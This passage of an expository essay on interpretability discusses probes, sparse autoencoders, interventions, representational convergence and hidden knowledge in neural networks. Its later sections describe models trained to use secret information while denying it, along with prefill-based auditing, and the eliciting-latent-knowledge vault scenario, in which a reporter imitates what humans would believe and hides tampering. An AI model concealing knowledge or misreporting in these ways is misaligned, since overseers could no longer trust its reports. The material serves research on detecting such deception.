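They then trained a probe for each square to predict whether it was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which only adds up weighted activity values, was wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 26.7% for an untrained network. A nonlinear probe, itself a small neural network, was wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with 25.4% for an untrained network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a nonlinear probe might compute the board itself instead of finding it in the network. The nonlinear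 probe's poor result on the untrained network is evidence against this, but training might have put the record of moves into a form that made the board easier for the probe to compute.

A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) removed most of this doubt by changing the labels to show whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), linear probes for these labels were more than 99% accurate from the end of the fourth layer onwards.

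The one-time pad helps to explain the difference, because a disc's colour is also an XOR-like combination, in this case of who owns the disc and whose turn it is. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and Black is about to move, or if neither is true. No weighted sum of ownership and turn can compute this. The network's activity contained information about the colours, but the network represented discs as "mine" or "yours" rather than as black or white. A probe can answer only in the categories the researcher gives it, so a poor score may mean only that the researcher chose the wrong categories.

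### How much a probe score shows

High scores can also mislead, because the input may give the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with a floor, which is how well simple features of the input already predict the property, and a ceiling, which is how well the full input could predict it. The gap between them is the headroom, and the probe recovers the share

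U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For Othello, Garg's floor uses which player placed each disc but never works out which discs changed colour. This alone gives the right answer for 80% of squares. The ceiling is 100%, because the moves determine the board. A linear probe for black, white and empty scored 74%, so

U = (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.3.

It did worse than a method that ignores the central rule of the game. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 99% and achieved 92% of the possible improvement, so the network keeps track of colour changes.

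Other well-known probing results vary in how well they hold up. Earlier researchers had used probes to read the coordinates of named places from the language model Llama-2. Garg found that fragments of the names, two to four letters long, already explain 61% of the variation in location for places around the world. Probes still recovered between 63% and 77% of the headroom for world and US places. But for places in New York City, the fragments explained 33% of the variation and the probes between 22% and 36%, so those probes gave no good evidence of a map of the city. Probes for a user's age, gender, education and social status also did no better than a classifier that read only the conversation. These conversations were role-played, and the people or programs that wrote them had deliberately included clues to those traits.

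A probe can also score low because the network's inputs contain little information about the concept. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several scientific studies, which requires estimating how much the true effects differ from study to study. On noisier data, the probe's score for this hidden quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.34, but the best possible score from the full input also fell, from 0.76 to 0.40. The probe reached about 85% of the best possible score in both cases, so the networks had not lost the concept.

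### Interventions

Even a probe score corrected in this way can't show whether the network uses a feature. To test that, researchers can change the feature and watch the output. Li and colleagues did this with the nonlinear probes:

1. Stop Othello-GPT partway through its calculation, and use the probes to read the board from its activity.
2. Choose one square and a new state for it, such as black instead of white.
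3. Adjust the activity in small steps until the probe reports the new state.
4. Repeat the adjustment at each later layer, because those layers also draw on activity that still reflects the old board.
5. Compare the moves that the network now favours with the legal moves on the edited board.

They tried this on 1,000 positions that could arise in a game and 1,000 that could not. Without the edit, the network's favoured moves had an average of 2.68 errors, compared with the legal moves on the new board, for the possible positions and 2.59 for the impossible ones. With the edit, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.06. No game in the network's training led to an impossible position, so it can't have memorised the right moves for one.

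A successful edit meets Harding's criterion of use much better than a probe score does. It shows that a pattern can control the output, but not that the network normally reaches its answer through that pattern alone. An edit strong enough to override later layers might also disturb the network in ways that never occur in ordinary play. The "mine" and "yours" features reduce the worry about complicated mappings that Sutter and colleagues raised, because researchers can change the network's representation of the board just by adding a fixed list of numbers to its activity.

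Interventions can also test whether a network uses the same concept in two settings. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single networks on both ordinary Othello and a variant of it. In one variant, a move changes the colour of only the outermost trapped discs. In another, it removes the trapped discs from the board. Chawla and colleagues used the features that linear probes had found for ordinary Othello to edit the network's representation of the board in the variant. These edits worked nearly as well as edits with the variant's own features, even when the two sets of features pointed in noticeably different directions.

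In a further test, both games had the same rules but the second used scrambled names for the squares. The probes for the two games seemed unrelated, with an average similarity of only 0.03 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. After one set of features was rotated to match the other as closely as possible, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions rotated in the same way. A single rotation of the activity, applied at any layer but the last, also let the network continue a game written in one vocabulary with the right moves in the other. This suggests that the network had in effect learned one game with two notations. Researchers rarely have an explicit translation between two sets of features and a way to check that it works. Chawla and colleagues edited all eight layers at once, though, and note that this may be more intervention than necessary.

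### Beliefs about a hidden process

A board has a definite state, but an agent often has to represent uncertainty. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) looked for probabilities in a network's activity. They trained the network to predict the next symbol in sequences generated by processes with hidden states.

Suppose a process has three hidden states, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then prints the letter of its current state with probability 0.85, or each of the other two letters with probability 0.075. An observer who starts with no idea of the state and sees the letter A should give the three states probabilities of 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. Before the next letter, the chance of a move changes these to about 0.77, 0.11 and 0.11.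 If the next letter is B, Bayes' rule gives 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05.

Each such set of three probabilities is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. The points that an ideal observer can reach form an intricate fractal pattern. Shai and colleagues found that a linear map from the trained network's activity to the triangle reproduced this pattern. For another process, they found that the activity distinguished between beliefs that give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. The network had therefore retained information about later symbols, even though it was trained only to predict the next one. Later work has begun to explain how the network does this. According to Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, it reaches the right point by adding up small corrections from each earlier symbol.

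Even so, this can't show which hidden process the network assumes. The bias model and the copying model of two coin tosses illustrate the difficulty. Before the first toss, after heads and after tails, an agent with the bias model gives "b = 3/4" probabilities of 1/2, 3/4 and 1/4. An agent with the copying model gives "m = heads" probabilities of 1/2, 1 and 0. In all three cases

p(b = 3/4) = ¼ + ½ × p(m = heads),

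so any linear probe that reads one belief can be turned into an equally accurate probe for the other. The geometry shows what information the network keeps about the future, but in this example it leaves open whether the network's ontology includes a bias.

### Sparse autoencoders

A researcher who uses probes must already have a list of concepts to test. One might hope to find such a list by looking at single neurons, but many respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activity as a sum of a few features from a long list, called a dictionary. Let x be the activity at some layer. The autoencoder calculates

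f = σ(Wx + b) and x̂ = Df + c,

where f contains a strength for each feature in the dictionary, σ sets most of these strengths to zero, each column of D is the pattern that one feature contributes, and x̂ is the reconstructed activity. W, b, D and c are numbers that the autoencoder learns by making the total

|x − x̂|² + λ × (a penalty for active features)

as small as possible. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature and try to describe what they have in common.

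If the method found the network's real concepts, larger dictionaries should eventually settle on one complete list of features that can't be broken down further. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features on GPT-2 Small, an early language model. About 35 to 44 features were active at a time.

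Leask and colleagues first moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these features made the smaller dictionary's reconstructions more accurate, so they must have added information that it had missed. The dictionary with 1,536 features, for example, had a feature for the phrase "make sure" that had no counterpart in the dictionary with 768. Other features made the reconstructions worse because the smaller dictionary already had similar ones, so it counted the same information twice. Removing the similar features first prevented this.

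They next trained a small autoencoder on the features of a large one to see whether those features had parts. A feature for Albert Einstein was roughly a sum of features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. To test whether such descriptions were informative, they gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick out the feature from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the large autoencoder's features.

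This happens because the penalty counts active features and ignores the length of the dictionary. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and shape, needs two active features for a blue square, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, needs only one. The penalty is therefore lower for the nine combinations, even though they add no information. Similarly, an information desk designed to minimise retrieval but not storage would keep a separate written answer to every question. In both cases, the concepts depend partly on what the designer chose to minimise.

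Dictionaries can also miss concepts that researchers know the network represents. According to the title of a 2024 report by Robert Huben and others, cited by Cao and colleagues, sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board features in Othello-GPT. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that features that seem to have one meaning can have several, and that dictionaries contain redundant features.

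Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and none of the largest autoencoders. They conclude that researchers should look for other methods or choose a dictionary size that suits the task. Many features in one dictionary had close counterparts in another, so the choice of features isn't arbitrary. A feature that appears in dictionaries of different sizes is better evidence of a concept than one that appears in only one dictionary. Still, the results are strong evidence against treating any single dictionary as the network's ontology.

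### Accurate predictions from an unexpected model

A network may also predict well without the model its designers expected. Kepler predicted the positions of planets by fitting ellipses to their orbits, and Newton later explained the orbits by a force that depends on mass and distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network would resemble Kepler's method or Newton's. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position, and its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

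Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet. If it had already been using Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough. Instead, its predictions were poor, even for our own solar system. When they searched for a formula to fit its predictions, they got a different and nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

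Vafa and colleagues train a network briefly on many small, invented tasks whose answers depend only on the true state of the world, then test how it extends them to new cases. In Othello, a network that represents boards should treat two sequences of moves alike if they lead to the same board, and should usually treat them differently if they don't. On scales where 1 is perfect, a network trained to predict moves scored 0.70 for treating the same boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained network of the same design scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves made the network more likely to confuse different boards, especially boards with the same legal moves. Networks trained to reconstruct the board often produced a wrong one that still allowed exactly the right moves.

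This result can be consistent with the probes that read the board with 99% accuracy. A probe trained on many examples shows that the information is in the network, while Vafa and colleagues tested what a network relies on when it has only a few examples of a new task. A network could keep a full record of the board for predicting moves and still rely on which moves are legal when it learns something else. What we call its ontology would then depend on the task, as it does for a person who knows relativity but moves chairs by intuition.

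Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, reply that the failure on orbits came largely from the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval an unrelated code, so the network had to learn which intervals were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly. They gave their own networks the coordinates directly and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. These networks predicted well, but the one that could use 100 earlier positions represented the shape of the ellipse and still didn't represent forces precisely.

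To get Newton's forces, they had to restrict the network to the last two positions. Two are enough, because over a short time step Δt

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) × Δt²,

where r is the planet's position and a is the acceleration due to gravity. Two points are too few for fitting an ellipse directly, so the easiest way to predict the third is to work out the force. The table shows how much of the variation in each set of quantities a linear probe could explain.

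| Positions the network can see | Forces | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

This is a good reply to the suggestion that the networks had only a jumble of tricks, at least for this simpler problem with one planet. But it doesn't restore the idea that accurate prediction leads to the true laws, since the network with Kepler's ellipses made the more accurate long-range predictions. The evidence comes only from probes, which score about 90% on either network even for the quantities it supposedly doesn't use. Without Garg's floor, or an intervention, we can't easily judge how much the remaining few per cent show.

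Researchers have continued to look inside neural networks for the rules of Othello as well as the board. In November 2026, Cao and colleagues fed illegal moves to Othello-GPT and found that linear probes could tell them from legal ones and distinguish the kinds of violation. They also built a detector that needs no labelled examples of illegal moves. It measures the distance between the network's activity before and after each move and detects changes in the usual pattern. Given one illegal and one legal move, the detector ranked the illegal one as more suspicious about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This rose to about 75% when the detector used features from the best of eight kinds of sparse autoencoder. Features can be useful for detecting errors even if they aren't the network's only possible ontology. Cao and colleagues leave open whether changing the activity would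 make the network break a particular rule.

### Do networks converge on shared concepts?

If different networks learned the same concepts, the choice of method for finding those concepts would matter less, and researchers could apply what they found in one network to others. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and others proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Their evidence includes comparisons between networks trained on images and networks trained on text.

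Researchers can make this comparison by giving many photographs to an image network and their captions to a language model. For each photograph, they find the ten others that produce the most similar activity in the image network. They then count how many of those ten photographs' captions are among the ten nearest to the original photograph's caption in the language model. This method compares patterns of neighbours, so it doesn't require matching individual features between the networks. Other measures compare the whole arrangement of the activity, including how far apart distant items are.

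Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that size alone can raise many of these scores. On measures that compare whole arrangements, two unrelated networks look more alike if their activity has more dimensions. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Networks with 12 and 24 layers have 288 chances to match well by luck, compared with 72 for networks with 6 and 12 layers.

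To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right photographs, and repeated the whole comparison many times. If 95% of the shuffled scores fall below τ and the highest possible score is 1, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the real score s is below τ. A raw score of 0.6 with τ = 0.5 would become 0.2. They applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models, using 1,024 photographs with captions. For a common measure of whole arrangements, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which things are close to which, but not on the distances between them.

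Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that correcting the best match over all layers can remove a real trend, so whether whole arrangements converge remains an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus about what networks are converging to. Agreement about neighbours therefore seems fairly secure. This agreement matters for ontology because members of a category tend to be neighbours, but it doesn't show that a category has the same boundary in two networks.

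Similarity between networks also doesn't show why they agree. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similarity alone can't determine what a representation is about, and recommends asking what role it plays in the system's tasks. The networks could agree because they have all learned how people divide up the world. Nearly all the networks in these tests learned from photographs people chose to take and text people chose to write. The photographs mostly show objects of a size that people can see and handle, and the captions describe what people found worth mentioning.

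A defender of the hypothesis could reply that networks will converge further as they learn from more varied data, such as satellite images, medical scans and protein structures. People also designed the instruments that collect this data and chose where to point them, but that doesn't make the patterns in the data artificial. If the data contains natural latents, finding them would help a capable learner, whoever collected the data. The tests with photographs and captions can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict agreement there. Their predictions differ most clearly for systems that learn from data of very different kinds or scales.

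### Concepts that people lack

Systems that learn with little or no human data might form concepts that people don't have. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that this will depend on the kind of concept. An advanced system may have no better way to recognise dogs than by the features people use. It is more likely to invent new concepts in theoretical physics and mathematics, where people keep replacing their own. It may also invent specialised concepts for particular activities, as people did when they decided that a piece of wood was a pawn.

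AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for directions in its activity that separate the lines of play it prefers from those it rejects. They kept a direction only if it passed two tests. Positions that illustrated it had to help a weaker version of AlphaZero choose the right moves in new positions, which suggested the concept was teachable. The direction also had to be easier to build from the activity produced by AlphaZero's own games than from the activity produced by human games, which suggested the concept was new to people.

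Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero would have chosen, and tried new puzzles of the same kinds. All four did better on the new puzzles. This is encouraging evidence that people can learn something from a network's internal activity that they had not learned from centuries of chess. But only four players took part, and because all of them studied AlphaZero's moves, some of the improvement may have come from practice with such puzzles. The players also learned from examples, so their improvement doesn't show that they acquired the same concepts as AlphaZero or could have put them into words.

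Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, so people will need new words for some of the concepts machines use, and for human concepts they want machines to grasp precisely. In demonstrations, they added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers that represents each word. One new word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made its answers more varied.

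People already understand length and variety, so these demonstrations don't yet show that the method can convey a concept people have never thought of. They do show that people can use a new word to control a model before anyone has defined it. Someone using such a word might have only a vague idea of what it represents in the model, and would have to learn the rest from examples, as the grandmasters did.

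## Telling what a network knows from what it encodes

A probe can find a fact in a network's activity even if the network never uses that fact or gives it as an answer. Suppose a language model outputs that Sydney is the capital of Australia, while a probe of its activity consistently rates "Canberra" as the better answer. The model may know the capital and fail to report it, or the information may be usable only by the researcher who has the probe. Researchers investigate such cases by comparing what they can read from a model's activity with its output.

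### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A single answer can be a slip or a lucky guess, so Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge by how well a model ranks many answers. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one. Relative to a method of scoring answers, the model's knowledge of the fact is

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

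External methods use only the model's output probabilities. One takes the probability that the model generates the answer. Another shows the model the answer, asks whether it is correct, and takes the probability that the model replies "True". The internal method is a linear probe trained on other questions to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. If the internal method gives a higher K than every external method, the model has what Gekhman and colleagues call hidden knowledge.

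In one example, the model Gemma 2 was asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW also makes an engine called the B58. Two answers were correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, which gives eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

| Scoring method | Highest-scoring answer | K |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of generating the answer | BMW | 3/8 |
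| Probability of replying "True" | BMW Group and Volvo Buses (tied) | 5/8 |
| Probe | Volvo Buses | 8/8 |

The full study used three models and about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question, had a language model mark them, and added the correct answer if it had not come up. On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external method, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

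A probe, rather than the model itself, picked out the correct answers. This differs from a person recognising a name they couldn't recall, which we would usually count as knowing it. The models could make little use of what the probe found. Choosing the answer that the probe rated highest among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates. Gekhman and colleagues studied only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They also tested each fact in isolation, although someone who knows that Paris is the capital of France should also know that Paris is in France.

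### A misplaced threshold

Some knowledge that seems hidden in a network has almost reached its output. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a small language model 1,200 logic problems, each asking whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the rest had been changed to make them invalid. The model answered "yes" to every problem, so it was right on exactly half of them. Yet when a valid conclusion was paired with an invalid one, a linear probe scored the valid one higher in about 96% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

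When the model has to choose between "yes" and "no", it answers "yes" if the margin

m = (output score for "yes") − (output score for "no")

is above zero. The margin was above zero for every problem, but it was usually larger when the conclusion was valid. Ranking the conclusions by m alone put the valid one first in 89% of pairs. Most of the information had therefore reached the output, where a badly placed threshold hid it. When Villuri and colleagues required m to exceed about 2.9 instead of zero, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect, mainly because it lowered the margins until about half of them fell below zero.

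| Parameters | Correct answers | Pairs ranked correctly by margin | Pairs ranked correctly by probe | Correct answers with a new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 50.0% | 88.7% | 96.4% | 81.0% |
| 4 billion | 93.2% | 97.9% | 98.9% | 92.7% |
| 8 billion | 84.8% | 98.0% | 98.9% | 94.2% |

In the larger models, the probe had hardly any advantage over the margin. The largest model gave fewer correct answers than the middle-sized one, mainly because 113 of its replies contained neither "yes" nor "no".

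In another test, the small model read a list of moves on a grid and judged whether a stated final position was right. For lists of four to six moves, the method found little hidden knowledge. The probe ranked 58% of pairs correctly, compared with 54% for the margin.

K depends only on which answer scores higher, so a misplaced threshold can't explain the results of *Inside-Out*. The tasks also differ, because a logic problem contains everything needed to solve it, while a model has to retrieve the maker of a bus from memory. Another finding by Villuri and colleagues is more worrying for this kind of research. When models wrote their own conclusions, ten simple features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted their correctness at least as well as probes did. Comparing short answers to the same question, as *Inside-Out* does, should leave fewer such clues.

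Probes may also detect that a question is easy, which any model's activity could reveal. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's own activity or a different model's activity on the same question. Overall, both worked about equally well. But any two models were usually right or wrong on the same questions, which could hide a difference. On factual questions where only one of the two was right, using a model's own activity gave an advantage of about 5%. It gave none in mathematics. This fits the idea that each model has memorized some facts that others haven't.

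Researchers can separate memory from luck more directly if they know what text a model was trained on. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public. On multiple-choice questions about things the text rarely mentions, probes scored 84% but the models answered only 54% correctly. The gap narrowed in larger models. On questions about academic texts, the largest model answered 83% correctly while the probe scored 71%, so a probe's score isn't an upper limit on what a model can express.

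Ye and colleagues also asked about events that happened after the models' release. They kept only questions that no model had answered correctly in 11 attempts without a list of options. Given the options, the models chose correctly 33% to 44% of the time. Some of these answers may have come from sensible elimination, but the models can't have remembered the events. A correct answer is weak evidence of knowledge when models can choose it this often without having the information.

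### Models that withhold what they know

A model might also fail to report a fact because its training taught it not to. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a fact but deny knowing it. One gave advice suited to the user's gender, another gave hints about a secret word, and the third followed instructions written in code. A smaller language model, acting as an auditor, then tried to guess each secret.

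The most effective methods didn't examine the models' activity. In one, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and let the model continue. With methods of this type, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the gender and coded-instruction models, but almost nothing worked when it asked directly about the secret word. Reading words or sparse autoencoder features from the models' activity also helped, but less. According to Cywiński and colleagues, this is because a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, so its activity at that moment may not contain it.

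These models show that a system can use information and still deny having it, so a denial is poor evidence of ignorance. They may be easier to audit than a model that acquires a secret during ordinary training, because each learned its secret in a single round of specialised training. For an earlier draft, the researchers trained two kinds of model without mixing in unrelated conversations, which left traces of the secret throughout the models' activity and made the internal methods look unrealistically effective.

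### The diamond in the vault

In all these experiments, the researchers could check their methods against known right answers. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask what to do when nobody can check. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond by operating a vault full of complicated devices. A predictor works out what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond while the camera still showed it. To predict that video, the predictor presumably has to represent the tampering, so people would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

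The obvious approach is to train a reporter, an extra part that reads the predictor's internal state z and answers questions. People can supply reliable answers only for situations they understand. Let v be the actions and the predicted video, which people can see. Training could produce either of two reporters:

- The direct translator computes t(z). It converts the predictor's state into human concepts and reports where the diamond is.
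- The human simulator computes h(v). It works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the video.

| Situation | Used in training? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Yes | No | No |
| A thief tapes a photograph over the lens, badly, and takes the diamond | Yes | No | No |
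| A thief tampers undetectably and takes the diamond | No | No | Yes |

In every training case t(z) = h(v), so the two reporters make the same number of errors, and adding more cases that people understand won't separate them. If people mislabel a case, the human simulator will score better because it copies their mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to obtain more revealing cases. For example, a person could operate the vault, tamper with the camera in a way that other people would miss, and supply the true answer. This would expose a reporter that imitates an ordinary onlooker, but not one that reasons as well as possible with human concepts and checks for every trick a person could devise. Such a reporter would still fail if the AI exploited a physical effect that people have no concept of.

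The problem gets worse as the predictor's ontology moves further from ours. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each position in the room, t only has to search the positions for a diamond. If it represents the room in terms of atoms or fields, t is much more complicated. A preference for simplicity in training could favour the direct translator when t is simple, because the human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason. But that model has a fixed size, whereas the translation can grow with no obvious limit, so beyond some point the same preference would favour the human simulator.

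People could instead adopt the predictor's model and use it to label harder cases. But the model that predicts best might have no variable for a diamond, just as the patch robot has none for a ball, and people would then need a translation before they could label anything. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives conditions under which a suitable translation must exist, but it doesn't ensure that training will find it.

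Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalising computation, because the direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed, while the human simulator has to make its own inferences from the video. They found cases where the penalty would fail, but they couldn't rule out a version that works. Their argument shows that training on questions people can check could produce a dishonest reporter, not that it usually will, and they found it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate.

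In 2021 they expected that by the end of 2022 they would either have made significant progress or clearly understand why the problem was hard. Work published in 2026 focuses on methods for existing language models. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model to behave appropriately under weaker and stronger evaluators, in the hope that it will then act as an ideal evaluator would want. *Split Personality Training* (2026) gives a model a second persona that can access the model's internal states and report on them. *MechELK* (2026) combines sparse autoencoders, probes and interventions, and reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive. This is useful, but researchers can calculate such a figure only when they know the right answers, which they don't in the vault example.

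### Testing probes for truth

A probe that could tell whether a network takes any given sentence to be true would be a direct translator for that one question. Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for treating the state that such a probe reads as a belief:

- **Accuracy:** the probe's readings are mostly right on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
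- **Coherence:** the readings fit together. If "Paris is in France" gets a probability of 0.9, "Paris is not in France" should get about 0.1, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change its probability.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state when it produces its output.

Each condition is a matter of degree. Accuracy can't require the model to be right about everything. Herrmann and Levinstein choose accuracy over reasonableness mainly because it is easier to test.

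Herrmann and Levinstein found that a probe's accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of sentences. Earlier researchers had trained probes that classified simple statements well, but their data contained no sentences with "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had therefore detected something that correlated with truth in the original data but not in the new data.

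*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) suggests that part of the problem is which layers researchers probe. In the early layers of a network, probes trained on plain statements separated true from false almost perfectly, but on negated versions they ranked nearly every false sentence above every true one. We would expect this if those layers encode the association between "Paris" and "France" but not yet the effect of "not". In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled both plain and negated statements well, so those layers do better on coherence, at least for negation.

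The evidence is mixed on whether networks represent truth the same way across different kinds of statement. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They often failed on other kinds, especially sycophantic lies, which tell people what they want to hear. But a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each. Several patterns of activity may track truth equally well within one subject, so training a probe on that subject need not select the pattern that works elsewhere. The mismatch with sycophantic lies was greater in chat models than in the models they were made from, so training a model to converse may change how it represents these lies.

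Herrmann and Levinstein describe an experiment that tests whether a model uses a representation of truth. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true and altered the activity that seemed to represent truth, to see whether its answers got worse. But a belief should also affect what a model does when nobody asks about it. Someone who stops believing that umbrellas keep people dry should stop recommending them for rainy days. The effects also depend on the model's aims, because more accurate beliefs would help an honest model inform people and a deceptive one mislead them.

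These results reasonably suggest that language models distinguish truth from falsehood internally, but they don't yet establish a single state that works as belief across subjects. Even a probe that met all four conditions on the available tests might be detecting something other than truth. Researchers can train and test probes for accuracy only on settled questions, where true statements are also easy to check online and are often believed by most people. A probe could therefore be a human simulator that has learned to detect what most people believe instead of what is true.

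### A log of thoughts

Probes for truth cover only one attitude a system might have towards a claim. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a more ambitious goal called thought logging. A thought logger would use facts about an AI system's computations, and perhaps its surroundings, to list what the system believes, aims at, supposes and considers probable. In his simple example, a chess program's log records the goal of winning, a judgment with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

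A list of active concepts wouldn't be enough to show what a network knows. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition leaves out the system's attitude toward it, and it matters whether a system believes that a war has started or has that as its goal. Chalmers notes that sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts, while probes can find whole propositions. Some newer probes identify which concepts belong together and can recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy", but they cover only a few types of statement.

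A log of everything a system believes could be infinite, since anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests recording only active or important attitudes. To answer the objection that AI systems have no minds, he allows attitudes in a broader sense, in which even a thermostat has a goal.

The main difficulty is that nobody has a complete theory of what gives an internal state its content, or makes it a belief instead of a goal. Chalmers thinks explaining content in terms of information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and explaining it in terms of use often leaves several interpretations open. Many philosophers hold that content depends on a system's surroundings, so two identical programs in different environments could need different logs of their beliefs and goals. Chalmers expects partial theories to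 be possible, and suggests AI systems will be good for testing them because researchers can observe nearly everything that happens inside them.

The log would also have to describe the system's concepts in terms that people understand, and Chalmers accepts that some propositions may need a new notation. If engineers trained the logger on people's judgments about what a system believes, it might learn to write the log that people would find most convincing, just as the human simulator reports that the diamond is there when people would expect it to be.
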